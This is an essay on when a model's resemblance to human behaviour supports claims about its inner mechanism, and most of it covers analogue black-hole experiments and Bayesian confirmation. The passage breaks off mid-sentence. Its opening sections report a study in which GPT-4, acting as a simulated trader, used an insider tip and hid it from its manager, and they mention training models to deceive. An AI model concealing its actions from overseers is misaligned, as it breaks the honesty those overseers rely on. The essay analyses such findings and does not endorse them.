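# When behavioral resemblance justifies conclusions about a language model's internal mechanism

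## What is inferred when a model behaves like a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their output often reads like the work of a person who reasons, plans ahead or hides something, and researchers and journalists often describe the models in those words. Whether the words also fit what happens inside the model is a separate question. It matters for safety because a model that misleads people by accident needs a different remedy from one that does so on purpose. It also matters for cognitive science, where some researchers hope to learn about human minds by studying language models.

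*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of an investment manager in a simulated stock market. GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and then kept the tip out of its report to its own manager. An observer who reads the transcript and concludes that GPT-4 intended to deceive is inferring the cause of the behavior from the behavior alone.

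Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips two coins to show how much the mechanism behind a behavior can differ from what the behavior suggests. One coin determines whether the program trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of its runs, the program trades and stays silent, as GPT-4 did, but it doesn't choose silence for its effect on anyone's beliefs. This isn't a serious alternative explanation of GPT-4's behavior, because repeated trials would show the program's reports matching its actions only half the time. But the example does show that the same behavior can occur without deceit, which Shkolnikov defines as producing an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. A transcript doesn't directly show knowledge or intent.

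### Same output, same function, same steps

An observer who says that GPT-4 deceived its manager may mean only that its report looks like one a guilty trader would have written. This is a behavioral resemblance, meaning that two systems match in their outputs, including their errors and response patterns. It assumes nothing about their internal workings. A stronger claim is that GPT-4 computes the same function as the trader. It would then report what the trader would in every relevant situation, including untested ones. For example, it would not mention the tip if the manager knew nothing about it, but would admit to it if the manager already knew and silence would gain nothing. A still stronger claim is that GPT-4 arrives at the report by the same steps as the trader. The model would internally represent that the tip was illegal and what the manager believes, and it would produce the false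 report rather than an honest one because of what the false report would lead the manager to believe.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, developed a vocabulary for such claims that cognitive scientists still use. *The Philosophy and the Approach* explains it with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the device computes and why. The register adds because shopping has rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the bill stays the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition satisfies all these rules. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and what procedure it runs on them. For instance, it might use decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The implementation level describes the physical parts. A child adding on paper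 may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two engineers once built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms compute addition, and each can run on many kinds of hardware, so we can know that two devices both add without knowing how either does it.

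A mechanism, then, is the set of parts and operations inside a system that produce a given behavior, described at a stated level of detail. The child and the register share a mechanism at the level of digits and carries but not at the level of transistors. The dispute about language models is mostly about the algorithmic level, and hardly anyone in it thinks that a computer chip works like nerve tissue.

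Even the claim that a model and a person compute the same function goes well beyond what a transcript shows. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates Marr's computational level with the mapping from inputs to outputs, and any set of tests samples only a few points of that mapping. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, give an example of what the sample can miss. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if the answer was 29. They attribute the difference to 30 appearing more often in written text, since a system built to predict text does better when the right answer is also a common one. A tester who tried only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that GPT-4 counts as people do.

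Errors in behavior can still count against a proposed algorithm, even when nobody can look inside the system. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Evidence from perception experiments led him and Tomaso Poggio to give up their first stereo vision algorithm as an account of how the brain does it, but they kept their theory of what the brain computes.

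### From people to models, and back

Every inference of this kind goes from a source system, which someone has studied or already understands, to a target system. In the trading case, the source is people and the target is GPT-4. The observer has learned from experience with people to link concealing a crime with an intention to conceal it, and applies that link to GPT-4. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the insides of neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this step tempting but warn against it, because humans and models often solve problems in different ways. They add that even if the step were sound, it would help less than it seems, since nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write either.

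Psychological tests have the same problem when researchers give them to models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses false-belief tasks, which ask what someone with mistaken information will think or do. Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 performed about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman then altered the tasks slightly, and the models did considerably worse even though the tasks still required inferring a false belief. A child's good score is evidence of an ability to track other minds partly because psychologists have independent grounds for thinking children have this ability, such as how early it emerges. Those grounds do not apply to a model with the same score.

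Other researchers reason from models to people. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models can suggest strong hypotheses about how the human brain learns and processes language. Resnik, one of their critics, asks them to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why we should expect the machinery in the aliens' heads to correspond to ours. As an example from nature of different mechanisms producing similar behavior, Resnik notes that sharks and dolphins both capture prey, but sharks rely on sensing electric fields and dolphins on echolocation.

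Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from sharks they could probe. I agree, but learning from the contrast is different from inferring that dolphins sense electric fields as sharks do. Futrell and Mahowald also expect some convergence, citing parallels between artificial networks and the visual system, though they grant that convergence in theory need not mean convergence in fact. A hypothesis that comes from a model still needs to be tested on people. The logical objection in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) is that if a network is a plausible model of human cognition on other evidence, one should expect it to behave like a person, but behaving like a person does not make it such a model.

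Researchers also reason from one model to another. Just as biologists study fruit flies and mice partly to learn about other species, interpretability researchers study small models, or models specially trained to show a behavior, partly to learn about the large ones in public use. These models have much in common, often including their general architecture, but Millière and Buckner point out that they can differ in training objective, data and size. Sharkey and colleagues worry that methods developed on toy networks will fail in the settings that matter for safety. When experimenters train a model to deceive, they can study how the behavior works and whether it survives later safety training, but Shkolnikov notes that they can't learn whether a model would have come to deceive without being trained to.

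The two directions of inference also differ in what an investigator can check. An investigator who reasons from people to a model can check the conclusion by examining the model's internals, if the company that made it gives access. Reasoning from a model to people is harder to check because, although the investigator can examine the model, the conclusion is about people, and the methods for looking inside them are far cruder.

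### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. It converts each token in the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new values from the numbers at every position in the text and adds them to the existing ones. Components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. The numbers at any stage are the model's internal activity. After the last layer, the model turns them into a score for each token that could come next, and a selection rule picks one. The rule may take the highest-scoring token, or it may sample, which means drawing at random with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

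Shkolnikov draws two consequences from this that bear on the trading case. First, when the model's settings are fixed, its state depends only on the tokens so far, so two runs with identical text up to some point are in the same state there, even if they then continue differently. Second, random sampling can produce a false statement even when the true one had the higher score. A transcript doesn't include the scores, so an observer can't tell from it alone which answer the model favored.

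Training sets a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. Later training turns the model into an assistant, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This later training can change the model's answers without removing the associations it learned in pretraining. Ku and colleagues describe how GPT-4 replied cautiously and advised against stereotypes when researchers asked it directly whether women are poor at management. But in a word-association test, it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding, and "Ben" with office and salary.

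Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, regardless of how the model does so internally. The imitation explanation for why GPT-4 might write like a guilty trader is that developers trained it to reproduce human text. This explanation is compatible with human-like steps inside the model but does not require them.

### Looking inside

To look beyond a model's text, researchers study features of its internal activity. A *feature* is either a direction in that activity (a fixed pattern across the numbers that make it up, present to a greater or lesser degree) or a learned unit that responds to an identifiable concept. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activity as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary.

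A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

*Steering* means changing a model's internal activity along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) steered Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for secrecy.

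*Patching* means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to find which part is responsible for an effect. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". A researcher reruns it on that sentence, but copies in one component's activity from a run on "The capital of France is". If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps cause the answer.

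### Raising a probability and making a claim probable

Evidence can support a claim without proving it. In one standard sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) contrasts this with a stricter sense, in which the evidence must leave the hypothesis more probable than not. For example, a positive test for a very rare disease raises the probability that the patient is ill, but the patient is probably still healthy.

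The Bayes factor measures the strength of such support. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Morey, in *Odds and probabilities using BayesFactor*, describes it as the change in the odds, as distinct from the odds themselves:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that before reading the transcript an observer gives a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that GPT-4 hid the tip by the same steps as a deceiving trader. The probability of concealment is 90 percent if the hypothesis is true, and still 60 percent if it is false, because human writing contains many wrongdoers who keep quiet. The Bayes factor is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. The transcript supports the hypothesis by raising its probability to about 14 percent,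 but the hypothesis is still probably false.

An enthusiast who started at 60 percent would end at about 69, and a sceptic who started at 1 percent would end at about 1.5. They can agree on how much evidence the transcript provides and still be as far apart as before. If they disagree about the transcript itself, they should debate the 60 percent probability assigned to human-looking concealment when no human-like steps produce it. If that probability were 90 percent, the Bayes factor would be 1, and the resemblance would not be evidence either way.

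The same evidence can also support incompatible hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an infection of unknown origin that does not respond to antibiotics, which counts against a bacterial cause and so lends some support to each of several viral diagnoses. GPT-4's omission of the tip may likewise make random error less likely while raising the probability both that it followed the steps a trader would and that it reproduced a familiar kind of story without them. The transcript may not favor either account over the other, which philosophers call underdetermination.

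## How a laboratory fluid could confirm a claim about black holes

Some physicists are in much the same position as an observer who has only GPT-4's transcript. They want to learn about black holes, which they cannot experiment on, by studying a fluid in a laboratory. The two are alike mainly in the equations that describe them. Philosophers of physics have argued for about a decade over whether an experiment on the fluid can be evidence about the black hole, and some of them have worked out what extra assumption the inference needs and how much support it could provide.

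### Hawking's prediction

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape, and its boundary is called the event horizon. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should nevertheless give off heat. His calculation combines quantum field theory, which describes matter, with general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Physicists have not unified the two theories. Hawking treated spacetime as a smooth, fixed background and worked out how a quantum field behaves on it when a black hole forms.

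In the usual informal picture, pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and annihilate each other. If a pair appears at the horizon, one particle may fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping particles look from far away like the glow of a warm object. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, call this picture imprecise but good enough for following the debate. In units that drop some physical constants, the temperature of the glow is

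T = ħκ / 2π

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and κ is the surface gravity, a measure of how strongly the black hole pulls at its horizon. Heavier black holes have a lower surface gravity, so they are colder.

The prediction that black holes give off heat, known as Hawking radiation, is almost impossible to test. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would be roughly a hundred million times colder than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the universe. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016) compares the task to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb. A much smaller black hole would be hotter, but nobody has found one. Most theoretical physicists still believe in Hawking radiation, partly because several different derivations lead to it.

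### A horizon for sound

In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying the effect in a fluid. If water runs down a drain faster than sound travels through it, sound from a loudspeaker underneath cannot escape upward. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, where "dumb" means "mute".

Unruh showed that sound waves in a suitable flowing fluid obey an equation of the same form as a quantum field near a black hole. Part of the correspondence is visible in a single term from each description:

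fluid: c_s² − v²

black hole: c² − 2GM/r

Here c_s is the speed of sound, v is the speed of the flow, c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its center. Each term falls to zero at the horizon, which in the fluid is where the flow reaches the speed of sound. If the fluid moves inward at a speed proportional to 1/√r, the two terms also vary with distance in the same way. Unruh could then repeat Hawking's calculation with sound in place of light. The calculation predicts that the sonic horizon emits phonons, the quantum units of sound, at a temperature that depends on how sharply the fluid accelerates there.

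For water flowing through a millimeter-sized nozzle, that temperature is about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far too low to detect at room temperature. Jeff Steinhauer, at the Technion in Israel, instead used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum system. In the experiment published in 2016, a narrow laser beam held a condensate of rubidium atoms in a thin line. Steinhauer swept a sharp step in energy along the line, so the atoms flowed faster than sound on one side of the step and slower on the other.

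Steinhauer detected the radiation indirectly, by measuring the density of the gas on both sides of the horizon in 4,600 runs over six days, according to Thébault. The densities were correlated strongly enough to indicate that phonons outside the horizon were entangled with partners inside it (the two shared a joint quantum state), as Hawking's theory predicts. Nobody could make this measurement on a black hole, because the partners would be out of reach. Three years later, Steinhauer and three collaborators reported that the sonic radiation also had the featureless spectrum Hawking had calculated, according to Quanta Magazine's *Philosophers Debate New ‘Sonic Black Hole’ Discovery*.

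Thébault thinks it is reasonable to read the 2016 result as the first conclusive confirmation of quantum Hawking radiation in an analogue system. He and his colleagues were more cautious in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann et al., 2019), where they wrote that the field still lacked an uncontested, repeated demonstration of the full effect. Even if the experiment is flawless, the philosophical question remains, because the experiment was done on rubidium rather than a black hole.

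### The trans-Planckian problem

Light loses energy as it climbs away from a black hole, and its waves stretch. The closer to the horizon a wave starts, the more it stretches. The radiation that a distant observer receives long after the black hole formed must have started extremely close to the horizon. According to Hawking's calculation, its original wavelength was far shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ meters. Physicists expect that spacetime is no longer smooth at that scale, and they have no established theory of what it is like instead, but the calculation assumes that it is still smooth. This is the trans-Planckian problem, and Unruh has called the assumptions behind the derivation absurd.

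The fluid has a similar problem. Sound waves shorter than the distance between atoms don't exist, yet Unruh's calculation includes them. But physicists know what fluids are made of, so they can calculate how the atoms affect the result. Unruh reasoned that if the atoms left the thermal radiation intact, physicists would have more reason to trust that the unknown structure of spacetime does too. In 1995 he simulated sound waves, altering their frequencies at short wavelengths as a fluid made of atoms would. The radiation that emerged at late times no longer depended on impossibly energetic fluctuations at the start.

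In 2005, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold found more generally that, to a first approximation, a wide family of possible changes to the physics of short wavelengths does not affect Hawking radiation, in fluids or in spacetime. Among other conditions, the result requires that the very short waves start in their lowest energy state and that the physics at that scale run much faster than anything around it. Without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody can be sure that real black holes meet these conditions.

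### From the fluid to the black hole in five steps

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, set out how an experimenter might reason from a source system such as the condensate to a target system such as a black hole. In their terms, the source provides an "analogue simulation" of the target if the following conditions hold:

1. A model of the source is accurate enough for the purpose at hand, under certain conditions. Here the model treats the fluid as continuous, and the conditions include a sonic horizon.
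2. A model of the target is also accurate enough under certain conditions. This is Hawking's model, with a quantum field on smooth spacetime.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form under those conditions, so that statements in one translate into statements in the other.
4. Investigators want to know how the target behaves but can't observe it.
5. They can put the source under the right conditions and establish that it shows the phenomenon, in this case sonic Hawking radiation.

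They then translate the result and conclude that black holes emit Hawking radiation.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that Hawking's model is accurate for black holes. The trans-Planckian problem puts that assumption in doubt, so Crowther and colleagues call the argument circular. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg agree that the assumption needs support from outside the two models, and they don't think the matching equations provide it.

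Dardashti (2016), in *Challenging Scientific Methodology*, a doctoral thesis that includes the text of the article, explains why with an example from school physics. Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force have the same form:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²  and  F = K q₁q₂ / r²

Suppose we could measure the force between electric charges but not between masses. Experiments on charges would then confirm Coulomb's law but not Newton's, because whatever makes an inverse-square law true of charges might not apply to masses. Experiments on the fluid are limited in the same way. An experimenter can build a fluid that satisfies the assumptions in Unruh's derivation, but cannot make a black hole satisfy the corresponding assumptions in Hawking's. In the worst case, the experimenter has built something into the fluid that black holes lack.

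Physicists know more in the case of the two forces. Both act in three-dimensional space, and quantum field theory attributes both to massless particles. Each of these facts contributes to the inverse-square form. The weak nuclear force, which heavy particles carry, doesn't have that form. This knowledge comes from well-tested physics outside either law, and it gives a reason to expect that if one law holds, the other does too.

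### What universality adds

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg propose to justify conclusions about black holes from experiments on fluids with a universality argument, which is an argument that a phenomenon does not depend on what the systems showing it are made of. Unruh and Schützhold give such an argument for Hawking radiation. If they are right, the differences between the fluid's atoms and the unknown parts of spacetime don't matter to the radiation, and detecting it in the fluid would support an assumption that both models need.

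They want experimental support for the universality argument as well as a calculation. Experimenters could supply it by producing the effect in media with very different microscopic physics, such as condensates, superfluid helium and light in special optical materials. In one such experiment, Silke Weinfurtner and colleagues found the thermal pattern in surface waves in a water tank, but they produced it by sending waves in, whereas a black hole would radiate spontaneously. Their experiment also tested only the classical part of the effect. Dardashti accordingly says in his thesis that the theoretical arguments for universality exist but the experimental support does not yet.

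*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) says the same two ingredients, universality arguments and diverse realizations, distinguish this kind of inference from ordinary analogy. It argues that if the evidence for robustness is too weak, defenders may have to accept that there are no actual cases yet of the special kind of confirmation they describe.

### The inference as a network of probabilities

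Dardashti and Hartmann's 2019 analysis, written with Thébault and Winsberg, puts the argument into the language of probability. It uses four statements:

- X: physics at extremely high frequencies does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum.
- M: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately, under the stated conditions.
- A: the fluid model describes the laboratory system adequately, under the stated conditions.
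- E: the experiment gives the expected result.

They connect them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow means that one statement directly affects the probability of another:

M ← X → A → E

X is the assumption that both models share. If X is true, each model is more likely to be adequate. If the fluid model is adequate, the experiment is more likely to succeed. No arrow connects A and M, so the experiment can affect the probability of M only by changing the probability of X. Someone who sees no such shared assumption should treat the two models as independent, and then a successful experiment leaves the probability of M unchanged, however well the equations match.

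Dardashti and colleagues derive the amount by which the experiment raises the probability of M:

P(M|E) − P(M) = [P(X) × P(not X) / P(E)] × [P(M|X) − P(M|not X)] × [P(A|X) − P(A|not X)] × [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

The three differences measure the strength of the three arrows. The paper's first theorem is that the result is positive if all three differences are positive and X is neither certainly true nor certainly false. The fluid experiment then confirms the claim about black holes, in the sense of confirmation that requires only a rise in probability.

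Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose P(X) is 0.6. Hawking's model is adequate with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false. The fluid model is adequate with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. The experiment succeeds with probability 0.9 if the fluid model is adequate and 0.1 if it isn't.

Before the experiment, P(M) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. The experiment succeeds with probability 0.82 if X is true and 0.34 if X is false, so P(E) is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.34, or 0.628. The formula then gives

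(0.6 × 0.4 / 0.628) × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.147

and P(M) rises to about 0.73. The Bayes factor for X is 0.82 / 0.34, or about 2.4. For M it is only about 1.9, because the link between X and M is itself uncertain.

### Why certainty about the shared assumption blocks confirmation

In the network, a better universality argument lets us learn more about black holes from an experiment on a fluid, but only up to a point. If a physicist is already certain of X, the experiment can't make X any more probable, so it can't make M more probable either. The formula contains the product P(X) × P(not X), which is zero when X is certain. With P(X) at 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, a successful experiment raises P(M) only from 0.892 to about 0.897. The physicist's confidence in Hawking's model then comes almost entirely from theory.

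Dardashti and colleagues use the same point to set aside shared assumptions that are too obvious to matter. For instance, the fluid and the black hole both exist in three-dimensional space, but we knew that before any experiment on rubidium. X, however, is open to doubt. They argue that its probability is not very low, because of Unruh and Schützhold's result, and not very high, because of the trans-Planckian problem.

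### More kinds of analogue

Their second theorem covers several kinds of source system, each with its own model and its own experiment. Each success raises the probability of M further, but by amounts that shrink toward zero. The total gain can never exceed

P(not X) × [P(M|X) − P(M|not X)]

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, so P(M) can't rise above 0.90. If every new kind of analogue has the same probabilities as the first, the figures are:

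| Kinds of analogue that succeed | Probability of X | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation. The ceiling exists because the experiments can at best make X certain, and Hawking's model could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to X. For example, it ignores the effect of the radiation on spacetime. Experiments on fluids cannot resolve doubts like this one, which concern only black holes.

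Even if repeating the condensate experiment made it certain that the condensate model is adequate, P(M) would rise only to about 0.75 with the numbers above, less than after a second kind of analogue. This supports the demand for experiments in different media, and it means that Steinhauer's thousands of runs provide much less evidence about black holes than about condensates.

### Whether experimenters learn less from fluids they understand better

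According to the third theorem, the more probable the fluid model already is, the less a successful experiment raises the probability of the black hole model. Dardashti and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, physicists would learn more about black holes from superfluid helium-3 than from condensates, because they understand the fundamental physics of helium-3 less well.

I don't think the advice holds in general. The probability of the fluid model, P(A), depends on three inputs: P(X), P(A|X) and P(A|not X). The proof raises all three at once, each contributing equally to the increase in P(A), and the net effect on confirmation is negative. But putting other changes into their own formula gives different answers:

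| Change to the example | P(A) | Gain in P(M) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.147 |
| P(A given X) rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.158 |
| P(A given not X) rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.064 |
| P(X) rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.085 |
| P(A given X) and P(A given not X) both rise by a tenth | 0.73 | 0.149 |

So the effect depends on why the fluid model has become more probable. Dardashti and colleagues mention a stronger theory of the medium and better control of the apparatus as possible reasons. Better control removes sources of experimental error unrelated to X. If it raises both conditional probabilities by the same factor, as in the last row, the gain in P(M) increases slightly, contrary to the advice.

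A stronger theory of the medium can have the opposite effect. Thébault reports that Recati and colleagues derived the Hawking effect for a condensate from a more detailed theory that still applies where the simple fluid description fails. A physicist who trusts that derivation expects the condensate to radiate whether or not high-frequency physics generally leaves the effect intact. P(A|not X) is then high, and the theorem correctly implies that Steinhauer's success is weaker evidence about black holes than the worked example suggests.

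Much of the disagreement about what the experiments mean also comes from the same probability. Some thought experiments suggest that spacetime might be holographic, with the interior of a black hole projected from information on its horizon. Daniel Harlow, a quantum gravity theorist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that real Hawking radiation should then contain subtle patterns, even though it would look thermal. Winsberg and the other philosophers concede that such possibilities weaken the evidence. In the network, these are cases where X is false but every fluid model is still adequate. A physicist who takes them seriously should set P(A|not X) close to P(A|X), which shrinks the gain toward zero.

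More kinds of fluid wouldn't help such a physicist much either. The calculation for several analogues assumes that, if X is false, each medium succeeds or fails independently. But if only spacetime is unusual, all the fluids will succeed, just as they would if X were true.

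## The circularity objection and the appeal to relevant similarities

Crowther and colleagues deny that experiments on fluids can confirm that black holes radiate, however many of them succeed. They are willing to grant that Steinhauer detected sonic Hawking radiation, and they accept that the equations match. Their objection concerns the assumption that Hawking's model fits black holes, and it runs as follows:

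1. A result from a fluid tells us about black holes only if Hawking's model fits black holes.
2. Nobody has observed that it fits, and no established theory of quantum gravity implies that it does.
3. Experiments on fluids can't show that it fits, because they examine only fluids.
4. If the model does fit, black holes radiate, because the radiation follows from the model.
5. Anyone who reasons from the fluid to the black hole has therefore assumed the conclusion.

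Hawking's model belongs to a wider framework that places quantum fields on curved spacetime. The second premise might be too strong if the framework's other successes support the model. Crowther and colleagues find only one other specific prediction that has been tested against observations, about slight variations in density in the early universe. The observations match, but the prediction also relies on inflation, a disputed theory in which the universe expanded extremely fast at the start. A rival theory, string gas cosmology, makes the same measurable predictions without the framework.

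Researchers also apply results from one system to another in ordinary experiments. A pendulum and a simple electrical circuit obey equations of the same form, so a physicist can use the circuit to study resonance in the pendulum. Crowther and colleagues accept this inference because physicists can check that pendulums obey the equation, but physicists can't make the corresponding check on a black hole.

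In their view, producing the effect in many different fluids wouldn't help. It would show that small-scale details don't matter in fluids, and it might suggest that if black holes radiate, their small-scale details don't matter either. But it wouldn't show whether black holes behave like the fluids. They conclude that the experiments provide a consistency check on Hawking's reasoning but no evidence about black holes.

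### What the theory describes and what exists

Crowther and colleagues say that experiments on fluids can confirm only that anything our current black hole theory accurately describes will radiate. They separate this from the claim that actual black holes radiate, which is what physicists want to know about.

The distinction is sound, but the experiments can still be relevant to B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a probability of 0.6, and that the theory accurately describes black holes with a probability of 0.5, independently of A. The probability that both are true, in which case black holes radiate, is 0.30. If experiments raise the probability of A to 0.9, the probability of both rises to 0.45, so in this example evidence for A is also evidence for B. Even certainty about A would raise the probability of both only to 0.5, a limit like the one in the Bayesian network.

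Crowther and colleagues also object to the network itself. They argue that Dardashti and colleagues, by drawing an arrow from the universality assumption X to Hawking's model M, already presuppose that black holes probably belong to the same class as the fluids. Crowther and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks it 75 percent likely that any system with the right functional design is conscious, and a dualist thinks it 1 percent likely. Both then observe thousands of conscious people. If each observation confirmed the functionalist thesis, the dualist would gradually have to accept that a very different system with the same design, such as the population of China as a single system, is conscious too. The dualist protests that observing people doesn't address whether such a different system is conscious.

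The dualist is right, but the Bayesian network already allows for this. Dualists expect people to be conscious whether or not the functionalist thesis is true, so for them the observations have a Bayes factor of 1. The example shows that some evidence can't distinguish between hypotheses, not that the reasoning is circular. For fluids, the corresponding dispute is over P(A|not X).

### The insides of stars and the mountains of the Moon

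The philosophers of physics Peter Evans and Karim Thébault answer the charge of circularity in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* by distinguishing an argument that lists its conclusion among its premises from one that uses a rule of inference to defend that same rule. They argue that the inference from fluids to black holes doesn't do the first. It requires only that Hawking's model have some chance of fitting black holes, and every inductive argument needs a starting probability above zero. If that requirement made an argument circular, no evidence could support any hypothesis.

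They then address the objection that black holes are out of reach. Light from nuclear reactions in a star's core travels only about a centimeter before it interacts with the surrounding plasma, so all the starlight we see comes from the surface layers. Physicists nevertheless have a well-supported theory of the reactions in the core. Isotope abundances in space rule out reactions that would produce the wrong isotopes. Estimates of stars' lifetimes and core temperatures rule out reactions that would run too fast or too slowly, and physicists measure the reaction rates with particle accelerators on Earth. Later, physicists detected neutrinos, particles that escape from the Sun's core almost unhindered. The first counts disagreed with the theory until physicists accounted for neutrinos changing type as they travel.

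The example shows that we can have good evidence about processes we can't observe directly, but it's less helpful as a model for the inference from fluids to black holes. Isotopes, starlight and neutrinos carry information from stars, whereas nobody has detected any effect of Hawking radiation from a black hole. Accelerators also use the same kinds of nuclei that stars contain, but rubidium is a different kind of thing from spacetime. Evans and Thébault consider this a difference of degree, and point out that astronomers can observe black holes in other ways, such as by tracking the orbits of stars near the center of the Milky Way. But those orbits test the classical theory of gravity, and the doubt about Hawking's model concerns quantum fields at the horizon.

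Evans and Thébault recommend inductive triangulation, their term for supporting one form of inductive reasoning with another, to anyone who distrusts inferences between different materials. Experimenters could find an effect in one medium, predict it in a second, and check the prediction. A record of successes would support such inferences. Evans and Thébault also argue that if we may reason from one kind of system to another, and from accessible systems to inaccessible ones, we may do both at once. This is too quick, because success in predicting from fluid to fluid, where physicists understand the small-scale physics, gives limited reassurance about a horizon, where they don't.

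Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, make a similar reply using an inference by Galileo. In 1610, he argued that the Moon has mountains and valleys because the wavy lines on its surface resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. His argument assumed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, as it does on Earth, which nobody had confirmed. If an unconfirmed assumption about the target made an inference worthless, Galileo would have had no evidence for lunar mountains.

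Galileo had the advantage of seeing the lines on the Moon, while an experimenter with a sonic black hole has no similar observation of a real black hole. The comparison therefore refutes the general rule that an inference can't rest on an untested assumption, but it doesn't show that the fluid experiments are good evidence.

The charge of circularity fails as a logical objection, but a more modest objection survives. The experimenter needs some reason, from outside the fluid experiments, to think that whatever makes the fluid radiate is also present in black holes. If that reason is weak, the experiments give only weak support for black hole radiation, and doing more of them can't fix this. Evans and Thébault accept much of this. They say that someone who gives the universality arguments a low enough probability can never regard black hole radiation as well supported by analogue experiments,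 no matter how many are done.

### When a universality argument is relevant

Several philosophers, including Thébault, doubt that the existing universality arguments supply a strong reason of this kind. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (2018), which he wrote with Gryb and Palacios, compares these arguments with the ones physicists use to explain why very different materials can behave alike, which build on Kenneth Wilson's work in condensed matter physics. The criteria include how wide a range of systems and how many observable quantities an argument covers, whether experiments support it, and whether its reasons for ignoring differences within one kind of system fit together with its reasons for ignoring differences between kinds. Wilson's arguments score highly on every criterion, and the arguments for Hawking radiation do less well.

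Crowther and colleagues also doubt a specific assumption behind Unruh and Schützhold's result, that one frame of reference is special at the smallest scales. Such a frame would violate Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. Conventional experiments suggest that this violation is unlikely except under strict conditions.

In *Putting theory in its place*, Field (2021) separates the strength of a universality argument from its relevance to a particular domain. She says an argument can be significantly relevant only if we know enough about the structure of the domain's small-scale physics or can test its large-scale behavior. Wilson's methods apply to materials that meet these conditions. For Hawking radiation from black holes, physicists have neither an established small-scale theory nor a way to detect the radiation.

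Field's position explains why the remaining objection is hard to answer with more theory alone. Unruh and Schützhold acknowledged that exceptions to the conditions of their result "do not appear to be unphysical".

### Hesse's three conditions

Nappo and Cangiotti agree that universality arguments provide little support at present, but they don't conclude that the experiments are uninformative. They base the inference on similarities between fluids and black holes instead, using an account of analogy that the philosopher Mary Hesse published in 1963. Hesse distinguished formal analogies, where two otherwise unrelated systems share a mathematical structure, from material ones, which can support predictions. A material analogy has to meet three conditions:

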